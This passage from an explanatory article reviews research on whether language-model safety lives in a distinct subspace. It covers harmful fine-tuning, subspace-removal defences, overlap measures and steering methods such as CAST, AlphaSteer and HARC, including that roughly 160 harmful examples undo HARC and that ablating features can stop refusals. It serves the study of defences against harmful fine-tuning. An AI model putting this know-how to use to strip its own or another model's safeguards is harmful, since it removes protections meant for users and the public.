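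The paper's own figures suggest that the two effects were not always equal. In Llama 2 7B, when half of the directions were kept, the subspace preserved 60% of the gain in mathematics and random directions preserved 50%. For harmfulness, the figures were 52% and about 23%. The gap between the subspace and random directions was also clearly larger for harmfulness in two of the Qwen models, and similar for both in the remaining two models. These comparisons are rough because the mathematics scores are rounded to whole percentage points, but they suggest that the subspace may matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics, although it is far from specific to safety.

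In the second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues tested a defence. They mixed harmful answers into the mathematics data, fine-tuned the models on the mixture, and removed the part of the weight change that lay in the subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and the benefit to mathematics. Removing the subspace lowered mathematics scores faster than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

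Next they measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlap, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. If safety had its own subspace, the changes from alignment and from harmful fine-tuning should overlap the most, since one builds safety and the other removes it. In every model, some other pair of changes overlapped more.

In the last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations recorded on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. The activations from all the sets overlapped more than chance would predict, and in some cases a harmful set overlapped more with mathematics than with the other harmful set.

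### Can both sets of results be right?

The overlap measure can miss a difference that a steering method could use. Suppose activations vary strongly along one direction, with readings around −3 for mathematics problems and around +3 for harmful prompts. The measure would count this direction as fully shared because it is important in both sets, even though a threshold at zero would separate the prompts perfectly. It misses the difference because a subspace includes both ends of each direction, while CAST and the refusal direction depend on which end an activation is closer to.

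The measure also covers only the directions along which activations vary most, up to a chosen share of the total variation, while AlphaSteer relies on the directions along which benign activations vary least. Harmful and benign prompts could overlap heavily in the high-variation directions and still differ in the low-variation ones, as Sondej and colleagues found for hazardous and ordinary biology.

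A method can also separate uses that share every feature if it takes context into account. Suppose a model adds one unit for cutting off a head and one for a human victim, and refuses when the total exceeds 1.5. The cook's request scores 1, so the model answers it. A request to do the same to a person scores 2, so the model refuses. Ablating the feature for cutting off a head would stop the model from refusing the second request and might make it less able to help with the first. A conditional method that acts on the total would affect only the second request. This example is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' results, because neither feature is specific to harm.

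The difference between weights and activations matters most for how long a safeguard lasts. Steering is applied to a finished model, whose directions no longer change. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute that the directions form a stable safety subspace that developers can protect while training continues. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo HARC, for example. Its developers suggest that changing so little of the model preserves its abilities but also makes the change easier to reverse. They expect HARC to be most useful for companies that keep their models' weights private, because outsiders can then send prompts but can't retrain the model.
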